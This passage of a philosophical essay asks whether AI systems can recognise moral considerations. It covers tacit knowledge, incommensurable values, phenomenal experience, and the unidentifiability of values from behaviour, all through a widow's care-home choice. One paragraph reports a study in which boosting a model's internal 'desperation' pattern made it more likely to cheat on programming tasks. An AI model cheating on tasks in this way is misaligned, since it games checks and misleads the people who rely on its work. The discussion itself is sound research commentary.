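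Particularism may even support this reply. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against particularism on the grounds that children learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them correctly to new cases. They concluded that there must be a pattern for children to pick up, since their success would otherwise be inexplicable. A particularist can answer that the pattern exists but nobody can state it in neutral terms. This answer leaves open the possibility that a network could learn the pattern from examples, as a child does.

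Some of Polanyi's admirers go further and say that neural networks vindicate him. Lowney (2026), in *Polanyi's Relevance for the Future of Philosophy*, says that Polanyi anticipated such networks while computer scientists were still working with symbols and rules, and calls their recent success a strong validation of Polanyi's account of knowing. Chuma and colleagues describe a commercial face-recognition system in which one network turns each face into numbers that no one can interpret, and a separate memory then identifies the face by a kind of majority vote. They say the system "knows more than it can tell". Two of the four authors work for the firm that sells the memory, so they have a commercial interest in the example. The paper also uses "tacit" in a limited sense, for information that shapes what a system retrieves but that the system could not state. It leaves open whether such a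 system really knows anything.

Their discussion of mathematical AI is more persuasive. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had replied to Polanyi that a problem-solver needs only a way to generate candidate solutions and a test to recognise a good one, helped by rules of thumb that people can state. In systems such as AlphaProof, a network proposes steps and a proof checker accepts or rejects the result. Chuma and colleagues think these systems support Simon's claim about tests. But the network selects which steps to try using numbers learned in training, not rules of thumb that anyone can state. This is fairly good evidence that a machine can acquire unstated judgement, at least where an exact test is available to train it, but no such test exists for tact.

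Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, asks more carefully what it would take for a language model to have tacit knowledge. She uses a definition from the philosopher Martin Davies, which sits between two others. A system has explicit knowledge if it stores a rule or fact that it looks up. It merely conforms to a rule if its outputs happen to fit. It has tacit knowledge if a single internal structure is responsible for all the outputs that share a meaning. Davies set three conditions:

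- The inputs and outputs mean something. A language model's do, since they are words.
- One common cause inside the system handles all the inputs with the same meaning. Everything about the Eiffel Tower's location, say, should go through the same mechanism.
- Inputs with the same meaning share some property that sends them to that mechanism.

Davies thought networks failed the last condition, because "coffee" produces a somewhat different pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding proposes a weaker condition. A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She thinks this similarity is enough to send related inputs down the same path.

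Budding relies on an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues as evidence for the common cause. They located the part of a model that seemed to store the Eiffel Tower's location and edited it to say Rome. The model then also changed its answers to differently worded questions about the tower, while its answers about other facts mostly stayed the same. If the model had memorised separate sentences, the edit would have changed only one of them. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to spread or changed unrelated facts, other researchers found that editing different parts of the model worked about as well, and the experiment used GPT-J, an early model.

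Her result supports the reply, but less than the word "tacit" suggests. Davies uses the word for how a system stores a fact, even one anybody can state, such as where a tower stands, whereas Polanyi was talking about skills that people have but can't explain. An experiment would support the reply more strongly if it found a single structure behind a model's judgements of condescension, across remarks with no words in common, and showed that editing this structure changed all of those judgements.

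In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling a Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart accepted that neural networks might learn without rules, but doubted that networks would generalise as people do. A network can always find some pattern in its examples, but it may not be the one people had in mind. The brothers thought a network would need something like a human body and human needs to see the similarities that people see. Budding gives the example of an image classifier that reliably labelled pictures of horses. Researchers discovered that it was responding to a watermark that all the horse pictures happened to carry.

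A model could have learned "respectful" in the same way, from polite phrases that usually accompany respect. Developers can test for this with unusual cases, such as a courteous insult, and a model trained on an enormous range of text has met many situations in which one appears without the other. So the objection no longer shows that a machine can't recognise these considerations, though it is a reason not to infer from good performance on ordinary cases that the model has learned the same concept. Lowney still thinks machines lack something important because they don't dwell in bodies or experience meaning, but his claim is about knowledge that requires feeling.

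### What experts say to each other

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, accept that networks come closer to human knowledge than earlier AI did. They object that models lack the conversations in which much expert judgement forms.

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists, sent a small group of them a paper by a university physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One recipient called it professionally done, but the physicists recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had few scientific achievements, and the journal and the paper seemed to draw on the same small circle of names. The style was slightly off, and physicists had long ago lost interest in attacks on relativity. One added that he knew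 about the risk of missing an unknown Einstein.

Collins and Thorne argue that physicists acquire these judgements as apprentices, mostly by talking within small groups whose members trust one another. Language models don't take part in those conversations. But much of the list looks learnable from text, and a model could look up an author's record in seconds. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria by reading. They doubt that physicists would accept a statistical measure of what the field takes seriously, since it would exclude every new idea at the start. Physicists considered Joe Weber's wild claim that his detectors were orders of magnitude more sensitive than anyone had believed, partly because he had earned their respect. To judge such cases, a model would need to learn when the usual warning signs don't apply.

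Their account of an early type of laser shows how such knowledge spreads. Scientists who built it from circuit diagrams put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode. This kept one wire short, which turned out to be essential, but people could copy the arrangement without knowing why it worked. The explanation appeared in print only later. On this view, a system that learns from text eventually gets such knowledge, but there is always newer knowledge it doesn't yet have.

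Collins and Thorne also claim that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people keep writing more down. In April 2025 they gave 20 models a version of the Monty Hall puzzle set after an apocalypse. In the original puzzle, a contestant picks one of three boxes, hoping to win a car rather than a goat, and must decide whether to switch after the host opens another box. The usual answer is to switch, because this doubles the chance of winning the car. All 20 models still advised switching, whereas all ten people who had heard the original puzzle explained considered that a survivor might prefer a goat to a car.

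This is a good example of a consideration that a formal solution leaves out, but the evidence is thin. The sample was small, the researchers discarded four further human replies, and the models are now about a year and a half old. Collins and Thorne predicted that models would soon handle the puzzle once people had discussed it online, so only success on new puzzles would count against them. Chuma and colleagues mention a harder case for Collins and Thorne's view, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that somebody found with Anthropic's Fable model in July 2026. The model could not have absorbed the answer from the literature, because it wasn't there. Collins and Thorne could fairly reply that they always allowed for machine discoveries in fields with fixed and agreed rules, but they would then be conceding that models do more than repeat what people have already written.

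Training a model on more written text would not answer the objection, because the relevant conversations are never written down. Recorded speech might help. Collins and Thorne think it has potential but call it dangerous, because expert groups control who takes part in their discussions, and a model trained on everybody's conversations would have no such filter.

Participation is the most interesting possibility, and Collins's own career suggests that it could work. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) describes how he learned to talk physics through long immersion among physicists, an ability he calls interactional expertise. He got it mainly from conversation, which is what language models do best. Collins and Thorne imagine immersing a model in such a community. They warn that it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, as Collins does, and that it would need the kind of structured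 exposure people get as they grow up and train. But they also speak of "exciting times ahead", which suggests that they think it is possible.

Crude versions of participation already exist. Beltoft and Galke describe Interviewbot, which generates follow-up questions during an interview, and Ethnobot, which asks people for short reflections while they use transport services. A similar system could sit in on the shift change at the care home. The staff might talk less freely around it, and it would then miss the remarks that matter most. Greater intelligence wouldn't solve this problem, because the staff's trust would depend partly on who else could read the system's records.

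### Whether computing with numbers forces a single scale

A neural network consists of numbers however it is trained, but this doesn't support the objection from incommensurable values, those with no common scale, because numbers can represent things other than amounts. Computers store the letter C as 67 and the letter D as 68, which doesn't mean that D is worth more. The numbers inside a language model can encode the thought "these two homes are good in different ways" as easily as they encode a total score.

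It is easy to write a program that computes with numbers but leaves some options unranked. Suppose it scores each home separately for company and garden, and ranks one home above another only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on one. Home A, with the friend, gets (8, 3). Home B, with the garden, gets (3, 8). A+, which is home A with window boxes, gets (8, 4). The program ranks A+ above A, but it ranks neither A nor A+ against B, which is the pattern in Chang's example. Nussbaum could fairly object that an 8 for company already misdescribes a friendship. The program shows only that arithmetic doesn't by itself impose a common scale.

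A single scale is introduced when a developer asks for one, as with the usual reward model, which gives each answer one number. Suppose people split evenly between homes A and B, so the two get the same score, and 95% prefer A+ to A. The standard formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so it predicts that 95% will also prefer A+ to B. If the homes are on a par, the real figure will stay close to 50%. The same mismatch would arise if half the population loved gardens and the other half loved company, so it doesn't prove that parity exists. In both cases the reward model misrepresents what people think. How training on such scores affects a system is a separate question from what the system can represent.

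The system may still have to recommend a home, but the family has to choose one too, and we don't take their choice as proof that they compared the homes on a common scale. A system that represented the homes as on a par could explain to the widow what each one offers and let her choose.

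## The objection that some considerations can be known only through experience

A system could describe both care homes accurately and leave the choice to the widow, and some philosophers would still say that it doesn't know what her dread is. It has read about dread but has presumably never dreaded anything. Their objection is about phenomenal knowledge, which is knowledge of what an experience is like for the one who has it. It goes like this:

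1. Some reasons consist in what an experience is like. The widow's dread counts against the building because of how it feels to her.
2. Only a being that has had such an experience can know what it is like.
3. The AI system has had no such experience.
4. So the system cannot appreciate that reason.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is only about appreciation. Most people who make it also want to conclude that a system that can't appreciate dread will fail to understand why dread matters, or will be unable to treat it as a reason. That further conclusion needs another premise, and most of the disagreement is about whether to accept that premise.

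Defenders of the argument also need a reading of "such an experience" that is neither too narrow nor too broad. If it means exactly what the widow feels, her daughter doesn't know what the dread is like either. If it means any experience at all, a creature that had only ever seen a patch of grey would count as having had one.

### Why feeling might be necessary

In *Moral zombies*, the Oxford philosopher Véliz (2021) argues that responding to moral reasons requires a capacity for pleasure and pain. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and protect the vulnerable without ever feeling sympathy or guilt. If a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie stops, Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, since it has never felt pain. By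 the same reasoning, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction. It can't want to relieve that person's aching arms, because it doesn't know what aching arms feel like.

Véliz says that for an AI that feels nothing, values are at most items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. The care-home system might store "dread of building: 7". People, she says, have something more like an internal laboratory, where they imagine what an action would do to somebody, flinch as they remember being hurt, and hold back. Véliz follows David Hume in thinking that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, and she concludes that "entities that do not feel cannot value".

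Psychopaths are her main evidence from human beings. Many are intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, but they show no remorse and little sympathy. She cites research suggesting that those with a higher pain tolerance tend to be more callous. That is only a correlation, and psychopaths differ from other people in other ways too.

The list is a fair description of the software Véliz discusses, such as programs that help expensive, low-quality colleges aim advertisements at poor and anxious people. It describes a language model less well, because a language model needn't store any such list. But replacing a list with billions of learned numbers doesn't add feeling, so her central claim still holds. Her remark that you can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons holds less well now. Anyone can argue a language model out of a recommendation, though she would question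 whether the model had recognised the force of the argument.

Her main concern is accountability. She fears that treating algorithms as moral agents will lead people to stop blaming those who build and use them. She says that whether an algorithm "understands" interests only philosophers. Someone could therefore agree with her about blame and still expect a system to find the dread in the file and explain why it matters.

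In *Consciousness*, an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, Vinding discusses an older definition of superintelligence by Nick Bostrom, which requires a system to beat the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom", but leaves open whether it is conscious. Vinding argues that the question of consciousness can't be left open, because wisdom includes being able to consider whether anything about suffering makes reducing it a priority, and whether extreme suffering should override everything else. To consider these questions in an informed way, he argues, one has to know what the word "suffering" refers to, which one learns by suffering. In his view, an unconscious system would be "less than clueless" about them.

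The point is most persuasive for the questions Vinding picks, which are about how much suffering matters compared with everything else. Even there, experience doesn't settle much, since everyone who has debated these questions has suffered and they still disagree. Few of them have endured torture or untreated cluster headaches, so a strict version of his standard would disqualify most human ethicists from discussing extreme suffering. If ordinary suffering is enough, he needs to explain how someone who has only had a toothache can understand torture. Presumably they listen to survivors, and an AI system can read what survivors have written.

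### What Mary learns

In papers of 1982 and 1986, the philosopher Frank Jackson gave the best-known argument that description leaves something out. He imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and screens, she has learned every physical fact about colour, including how light of each wavelength affects the eye and brain and what people say when they look at a ripe tomato. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato herself. It seems obvious that she learns what red looks like. But she already knew all the physical facts, so Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical. He later rejected this conclusion, and philosophers still disagree about where the argument goes wrong.

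Suppose a system knows everything about pain except how it feels. It knows which nerves fire, how people distinguish a burn from a cramp, what relieves each one and what people will give up to avoid them. What the system lacks depends on what Mary learns when she sees the tomato.

If Jackson's original conclusion is right, the system is missing a fact. But in 1982 Jackson also believed that the felt qualities of experience have no effects on the physical world. In that case the feel of the dread isn't what silences the widow in the car, and a system without the missing fact could still predict everything she says and does. If the feeling does affect her behaviour, it leaves traces that a system can learn from, even if they don't convey the feeling itself.

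Lawrence Nemirow and David Lewis answered that Mary learns no new fact but gains the ability to imagine red, remember it and recognise it on sight. On this view, the system knows every fact about pain but lacks some useful skills. A nurse who wonders whether a new hoist will frighten a resident can imagine being lifted in it herself, whereas the system has to reason from what people have reported about that hoist or similar devices. The system might therefore predict the resident's reaction less well, or it might do better because the nurse may be less easily frightened than the resident. Testing this would require comparing their predictions with how residents actually react.

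Brian Loar and others answered that Mary learns a fact she already knew, but under a new concept, much as someone who knows that a glass contains H2O might learn that it contains water. Before she left the room, Mary could think about the experience of red only in scientific terms. Afterwards, she also had a concept that people get by having the experience. If this answer is right, the system isn't missing any facts about pain, which seems like the best result for it.

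But a new way of thinking about a known fact can change what a person does. John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag. He knew that this shopper was making a mess, but he didn't rearrange the bag in his own trolley until he thought "I am making a mess". A system might similarly know that the widow is in a state people will pay to escape, but lack the thought "this hurts", which usually moves people to help. This answer therefore gives the system complete knowledge but leaves open whether that knowledge would affect its conduct.

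### Pains that people have never had

Mary is an imperfect model for the system because she has seen black and white and has presumably had toothache. Véliz relies on this kind of difference. She accepts that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, and says it is enough to have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. People fill in the rest by testimony and comparison. For example, a man who remembers having a kidney stone learns a good deal about labour when his sister tells him it was worse.

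A system that has never felt anything would know many such comparisons without having feelings of its own to compare, but this may not matter much for a decision. If you had a price list in a currency you'd never used, with a loaf at 3, a coat at 90 and a month's rent at 900, you could tell that the rent is worth ten coats, and you could shop sensibly for somebody else. Likewise, a system could learn from people's reports that residents will accept a higher fee, a smaller room and a longer journey for their relatives to get away from a place they dread. That is most of what it needs to rank the two homes. But you couldn't learn from the price list why anyone wants a coat, and Véliz would say that this is the knowledge that matters.

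In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) replies directly to Véliz by distinguishing between knowing pain from the inside and having the concept we use when somebody else is in pain. An entity with only that concept would know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations. Semler defines moral understanding using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, none of which obviously requires feeling. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, draw the right conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in a similar new case.

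Semler also questions how much a little personal experience contributes. Mel has felt ordinary sadness, but she doesn't understand depression as a result, and a depressed friend could reasonably object if she claimed to. People also understand why it is wrong to hurt octopuses without having any idea what it is like to be one.

These examples show that our own experience is a poor guide to the details of someone else's. They are less effective against the idea that understanding requires at least some experience of feeling bad. Mel has felt bad before, and people object to hurting octopuses because they assume that it causes pain, which they know from experience. Semler acknowledges that everyone in the examples is conscious, that nothing that now exists has moral understanding without consciousness, and that the claim is therefore partly speculative. Semler asks defenders of the requirement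 why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and how knowing what one pain feels like helps with morality in general. Vinding could answer that until you have been in pain, you don't really know what you are calling bad. That is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't identify any moral question that the system would get wrong.

When researchers have tested people's judgements about experiences, having an inner life has helped less than one might expect. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 matched healthy people and asked about their moods at random moments for a week. The patients' moods were about as good as those of the healthy group, but healthy people who imagined being on dialysis expected to be much less happy than the patients were. Their own experience of illness and inconvenience misled them. They would have judged more accurately from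 a table of the patients' reported moods, which an AI system could read as well as anyone.

Having been through the same thing doesn't guarantee sympathy. In experiments by Rachel Ruttan, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loran Nordgren (2015), people who had been bullied felt less compassion than others did for a bullied teenager who lashed out. They seem to have remembered that they coped but forgotten how hard it was. A carer who got over her own bereavement quickly could be less likely than others to take the widow's silence seriously. This weakens the assumption that whoever has felt something will recognise it best in others, though it doesn't show that a system without any experience would do well.

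### Whether caring requires feeling

Véliz's claim that only beings that feel can value anything is about motivation as well as knowledge. Semler points out that most philosophers reject the idea that people always act for their own pleasure. A tired nurse may check on a resident because it is right, without getting any pleasure from it. On the usual theory, a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, so a system that feels nothing could still desire other people's wellbeing.

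In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers describes "philosophical Vulcans", imaginary beings who consciously see, think and act but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They are more extreme than the Vulcans in *Star Trek*, but they can still judge that advancing science or helping those around them is important, and work towards it for that reason. If such beings are possible, valuing doesn't require pleasure or pain. Chalmers also notes that neuroscientists attribute wanting and liking to different systems in the brain and argue that each can occur without the other.

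A Vulcan nurse might think it very important that the widow isn't frightened, and arrange everything accordingly, without knowing what fright is like. She would have concern without appreciation, though Véliz thinks the two go together. But she would still be conscious. Chalmers is inclined to think, speculatively, that things can be genuinely meaningful only to a conscious being. If he is right, the Vulcan example doesn't support the view that a system with no experiences of any kind could have such concern.

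Companies are not a very convincing example of moral agents that feel nothing, because they contain people who feel. Semler notes that many philosophers hold companies morally responsible without supposing that they are conscious. One way to defend this is Daniel Dennett's view that anything has beliefs and desires if attributing them reliably predicts what it does. By that standard a care company can want its residents to feel safe, and perhaps a machine can too. But if the company changes its night rota because residents were frightened, it's probably because a night nurse noticed and felt sorry for them. A company that became considerate without anyone in it caring about anything would be a much more convincing example.

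Levy's argument in *Consciousness Ain't All That* (2024) might show that fewer reasons depend on feeling than it seems. His subject is what gives a being moral worth, not who can know about it, but he argues that philosophers often credit felt experience with effects that come from information. Gwen Bradford, for example, imagines a prisoner who wants his children to flourish but can't find out whether they are. She says that he would be much better off if he were consciously aware that they were flourishing. Levy agrees, but thinks this is because the prisoner would have the information. A machine could in principle have information in this sense, which requires only that the information be available to the rest of the machine's thinking.

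Levy suspects that even the warmth of friendship may not be entirely conscious. People who can't recognise faces can still respond emotionally to familiar ones, but they can't use that response to identify the person, which suggests that they aren't aware of it. The argument is ingenious, but its bearing on friendship is rather indirect. Levy makes an exception for pain, which seems to him bad largely because of how it feels.

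In the care home case, much of the value of the widow's breakfasts may lie in the shared history and in the fact that somebody would notice if she didn't turn up. A system could know all of that without having had a friend. Her dread is more like pain, because it matters for how it feels. If Levy is right, fewer reasons are of this kind than the argument might suggest, but the dread is still one of them, and it is her most urgent reason.

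### How much description can teach

John Locke told of a blind man who thought hard about colours and announced that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought people can't get the idea of a colour from words. Semler reports a subtler claim from some recent philosophers. They say a woman born blind could have a device that identified the colour of everything she touched and still not grasp how colours connect with moods, because those connections depend on how the colours look. Semler disagrees, arguing that she could learn that blue calms people, find out why, and guess that red suggests anger because blood and fire are red.

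In *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults*, Judy Kim and colleagues (2021) tested what people born blind know about colour. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red, but both groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. They expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more reliably than two cars would, and they gave similar explanations. They also made similar inferences about invented objects, so the blind participants weren't just repeating things they had heard. Conversation seems to have taught them what colour is for better than it taught them which things have which colours.

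This gives some reason to think a system could learn from text why something matters, since the blind participants got that kind of question right. But these participants lacked only one sense. They had touched bananas and stood in the sun, and could feel pleasure and pain, while the system in the argument has never felt anything. The study also doesn't measure whether the participants knew what yellow looks like, which a questionnaire can't measure.

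Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison with language models. They asked OpenAI's models to judge the similarity of pairs of colours, musical pitches, tastes and other sensations, identified in text. The models' judgements correlated with people's in all six domains and reproduced the colour wheel, in which violet lies next to red even though the two are at opposite ends of the spectrum. Violet and red are similar only in how they look to people, so the models had learned something about the structure of human experience from what people write.

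The results are worse for bodily experience. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025), Qihui Xu and colleagues had models from OpenAI and Google rate about 4,400 words that people had already rated on many scales. The scales included how pleasant a word is, how strongly people experience the thing by smell or touch, and how much it involves the hands or feet. The models' ratings were closest to people's on scales that have little to do with the senses, including emotional ones such as pleasantness. They were further off on the senses and furthest off on bodily movement. The models are now several generations old, so the size of the gap is probably out of date.

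The gap may exist partly because people write a lot about what upsets them and very little about which muscles they use to get out of a chair. A care-home system could therefore be quite good on grief and shame but still miss how it feels to stand on a cold bathroom floor while a stranger washes under your arm. In Xu's study, models also trained on images were closer to people on the visual scales. Training on images presumably didn't give those models feelings, so at least some of the gap comes from missing information rather than missing experience.

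Models have done best on emotional concepts. Katja Schlegel and colleagues (2025) gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence, with questions such as which emotion a situation would cause or what would help somebody who was upset. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people in the studies that validated the tests. This is good evidence that the models can tell from a short description what somebody is likely to be feeling, but not that they know what the feeling is like, because a moral zombie would get the same marks.

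Researchers can also look inside a model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), a team at Anthropic took 171 words for emotions, had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each one, and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with it. The patterns also appeared outside the stories. When a user described taking a painkiller, the fear pattern grew stronger as the dose became more dangerous. Artificially strengthening the desperation pattern made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks it couldn't complete honestly.

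This supports the claim that a system that predicts people well must contain something that varies with what they feel. It also shows that these internal states do some of what emotions do in people, and Levy thinks much of the value lies in that sort of role. But the researchers don't claim that the model feels anything. They found the patterns using stories about invented characters, so the patterns could be detailed knowledge about fear without being fear. Someone who believes an emotion is whatever plays the right role in guiding thought and behaviour will find the result more suggestive than Véliz would.

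### Whether an AI system has experiences

The argument also assumes that the AI system has never felt anything, which nobody has established. Véliz admits that she can't prove it, but she thinks there isn't enough evidence to believe that algorithms feel, any more than rocks do. She suspects that feeling may need a biological body with a heart that can race. Chalmers is more open to the possibility. In 2023 he listed several things that consciousness might require and that AI systems of the time seemed to lack, including senses, a body, a model of the world and unified agency. He thinks it quite possible that systems with all of them would be conscious, but finds it much less clear that they would feel pleasure or suffering. An AI system could then think consciously about the widow without knowing what dread is like.

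Asking a language model whether it has feelings provides little evidence either way. People have written a great deal about their inner lives, so a model trained on their writing could produce a moving description of dread whether or not it had ever felt any. Its developer can also train it to deny having feelings, so a denial would be just as uninformative.

In 2017, the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a way around this, the AI Consciousness Test. The developer first keeps the system from learning anything people have said about consciousness or know about how the brain produces it. Examiners then ask the system increasingly hard questions. They might begin with whether it thinks of itself as anything more than its physical parts. Later they test whether it can make sense of swapping bodies with someone or surviving its own death, and whether it can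 discuss the philosophical puzzle of why there is experience at all. At the most demanding stage, they see whether it comes up with such ideas by itself. People easily follow stories about ghosts and body-swaps, apparently because they know from experience that they have an inner life. If a machine arrived at the same ideas without having heard them from anyone, the simplest explanation might be that it has an inner life too.

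Failing the test wouldn't show much, since babies and dogs would fail it and almost everyone thinks they feel pain. Passing it might not convince everyone. David Billy Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel (2021) objected that people who doubt clever conversation is a sign of consciousness have little reason to be persuaded by more of it.

Schneider's test can't be used on ordinary language models, because their training text is full of ghost stories, diaries and philosophy papers. A developer could try to train a model without any text about inner life, but it is hard to decide what to exclude. Philosophy papers would be easy enough to remove, but "she felt sick at the thought of it" also describes an inner life, and so does the daughter's email about the drive past the old building. A model trained without such sentences could be tested, but it would be of very little use to the widow.

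## The objection that data about people does not settle what they value

A further objection is that no record of what the widow says and does could be good enough to show what she cares about, because very different values can produce the same behaviour and so fit the data equally well. Researchers call this unidentifiability. The problem would remain even if a system didn't need to feel dread to understand her.

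Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a strong version of the claim in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, a set of methods used to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. Most of these methods assume that people pursue their goals well, apart from random slips. They asked what a system could infer without that assumption.

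### One record, three explanations

Suppose the widow has moved into the more expensive home, where she still has breakfast with her friend. Every spring her family offers her a room in a cheaper home across town, and she refuses.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide the cause of her behaviour into two parts. The reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much she values it. The planner, p, is whatever gets her from those values to a choice, including her biases, habits and mistakes. Together they produce her policy, π, which is the full list of what she does in every situation:

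p(R) = π

The family can observe π, but they want to know R. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of staying | Value of moving | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She values her friend and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the option she values more |
| She wants to leave and chooses badly | 0 | 1 | Takes the option she values less |
| She has no preference and acts from habit | 0 | 0 | Says no to every offer |

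She refuses in all three cases. The second explanation can be true in everyday life, even though it looks perverse. She might long to be nearer her grandchildren but say no each spring because she can't face a week of packing. Each explanation calls for a different response from her family. If the first is right, they should stop asking. If the second is right, they should offer to do the packing. If the third is right, they may as well save the money.

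According to the theorem, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof is one line long. A planner could always produce the behaviour the family observed, whatever values it is given. The record is therefore compatible with any set of values, including one in which the widow cares only about stamps.

### Why more observation doesn't help

Watching the widow for longer need not settle why she refused earlier offers. If her friend dies and she accepts the next one, this suggests she had been staying for the friend, but the other explanations can be adjusted to fit it too. Her habit may be to refuse while the friend is alive and accept afterwards. Or she may have wanted to leave while the friend was alive and to stay once the friend was dead, and chosen wrongly both times.

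Armstrong and Mindermann's argument holds however much the observer watches, because they assume the observer already knows the person's whole policy and can predict everything she would do. Other kinds of unidentifiability are less troublesome. Doubling all of the widow's values would leave her choices unchanged, but it wouldn't change what she prefers either. And if she always chose well, seeing her in enough different situations would narrow down what she wanted. Neither point helps when the observer doesn't know how well she chooses. This is a problem for the prediction argument, since a system could in principle forecast every refusal without establishing why she refuses.

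Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about a helper that has no idea which reward function is true. Whatever the helper does, at least one reward function it can't rule out would make the loss at least half the largest possible loss.

### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

Scientists face a similar difficulty when they draw a curve through some points, since infinitely many curves would fit. They usually choose a simple one. But a preference for simplicity doesn't rule out the stranger explanations of the widow's refusals, even though they sound contrived.

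Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity, K, as Yudkowsky does, by the length of the shortest program. The argument then has three steps:

1. Any pair of planner and values that fits her behaviour can also generate it, by running the planner on the values. So a description of the pair is nearly a description of the behaviour, and K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c, where c is the length of a short instruction.
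2. Someone who has a description of her behaviour can turn it into a degenerate pair, one that fits but explains nothing, by adding another short instruction. One such pair says that she values nothing and that her planner is simply her behaviour written out. Another says that she values doing exactly what she does, and always does what she values most. A third says that everything she does is what she values least, and that she always picks the worst option. Each of these has a complexity of at most K(π) + c.
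3. Putting the two together, each degenerate pair has a complexity of at most K(p, R) + 2c, whichever pair (p, R) is the true one. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

The true pair is probably much more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann point to an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of somebody's planner would have to include the size of every such bias. If the true pair is more complex, a preference for simplicity would favour the degenerate pairs over it. They argue that it is more complex but don't prove it.

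The most damaging point in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" is that simplicity can barely distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Suppose we have a true pair of descriptions, one of what a person values and one of how she acts on those values, including her mistakes. Putting a minus sign in front of both gives a new pair, in which she values the reverse of what she really values and makes the reverse of her real mistakes. The new pair predicts the same behaviour and is only a couple of symbols longer, so it is almost as simple as the true one.

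This result depends on the programming language, because somebody could design one in which the true pair is a single character. Even in an ordinary language, a few extra symbols make some difference, since the usual way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. But the advantage would go to whichever version is shorter in that language, and that has nothing to do with the widow.

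### Where people get the missing assumptions

The widow's relatives would not seriously consider that she hates her friend and keeps choosing breakfast with her by mistake, yet the theorem applies to them as much as to a computer. People constantly judge what others want and where they are going wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about one another that they didn't get from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions.

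*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples of the assumptions people make when judging what others value. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry and not enjoying it. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. Others concern how to extend a person's preferences to situations they have never faced. People are often unaware of making such assumptions, and Gorman and Armstrong think that writing out a full list by hand would be far too complicated.

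The theorem therefore shows that nobody can infer values from behaviour without assumptions that the behaviour doesn't supply, but it leaves open whether a language model has those assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong say that a system needs at least some labelled examples to learn values. The human writing that language models are trained on contains a great many sentences that work rather like labels. For example, "Mum won't move because she'd miss Joan" connects a refusal with a reason.

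A strict defender of the objection could reply that writing an email is also behaviour, and that nothing in the formal setting makes the daughter's explanation truer than anything else she might say. That is correct, but it is as much a reason to distrust the daughter as to distrust a model. A model that predicts such explanations well has learned how people interpret one another. Its users supply the remaining assumption, that this practice is a guide to what someone values, just as people do when they ask a sensible friend for advice.

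This reply seems enough to answer the claim that an AI system couldn't recognise values at all, but it has a drawback, because people's assumptions differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another experiment, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions in a survey can change what people report about their own values. A model trained on many people's writing learns a mixture of these assumptions, and the one it applies may depend on the wording of the request. For example, if a family asks why Mum is being so stubborn, the model might answer on the assumption that she is.

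### What mistakes can reveal

Developers already make an assumption of this kind when they train a reward model. The standard formula treats raters as noisily rational, which means they usually pick the answer they value more and make fewer mistakes when the difference in value is large. Developers can derive a definite set of scores from raters' comparisons partly because the formula fixes the planner (the rule linking values to choices) in advance.

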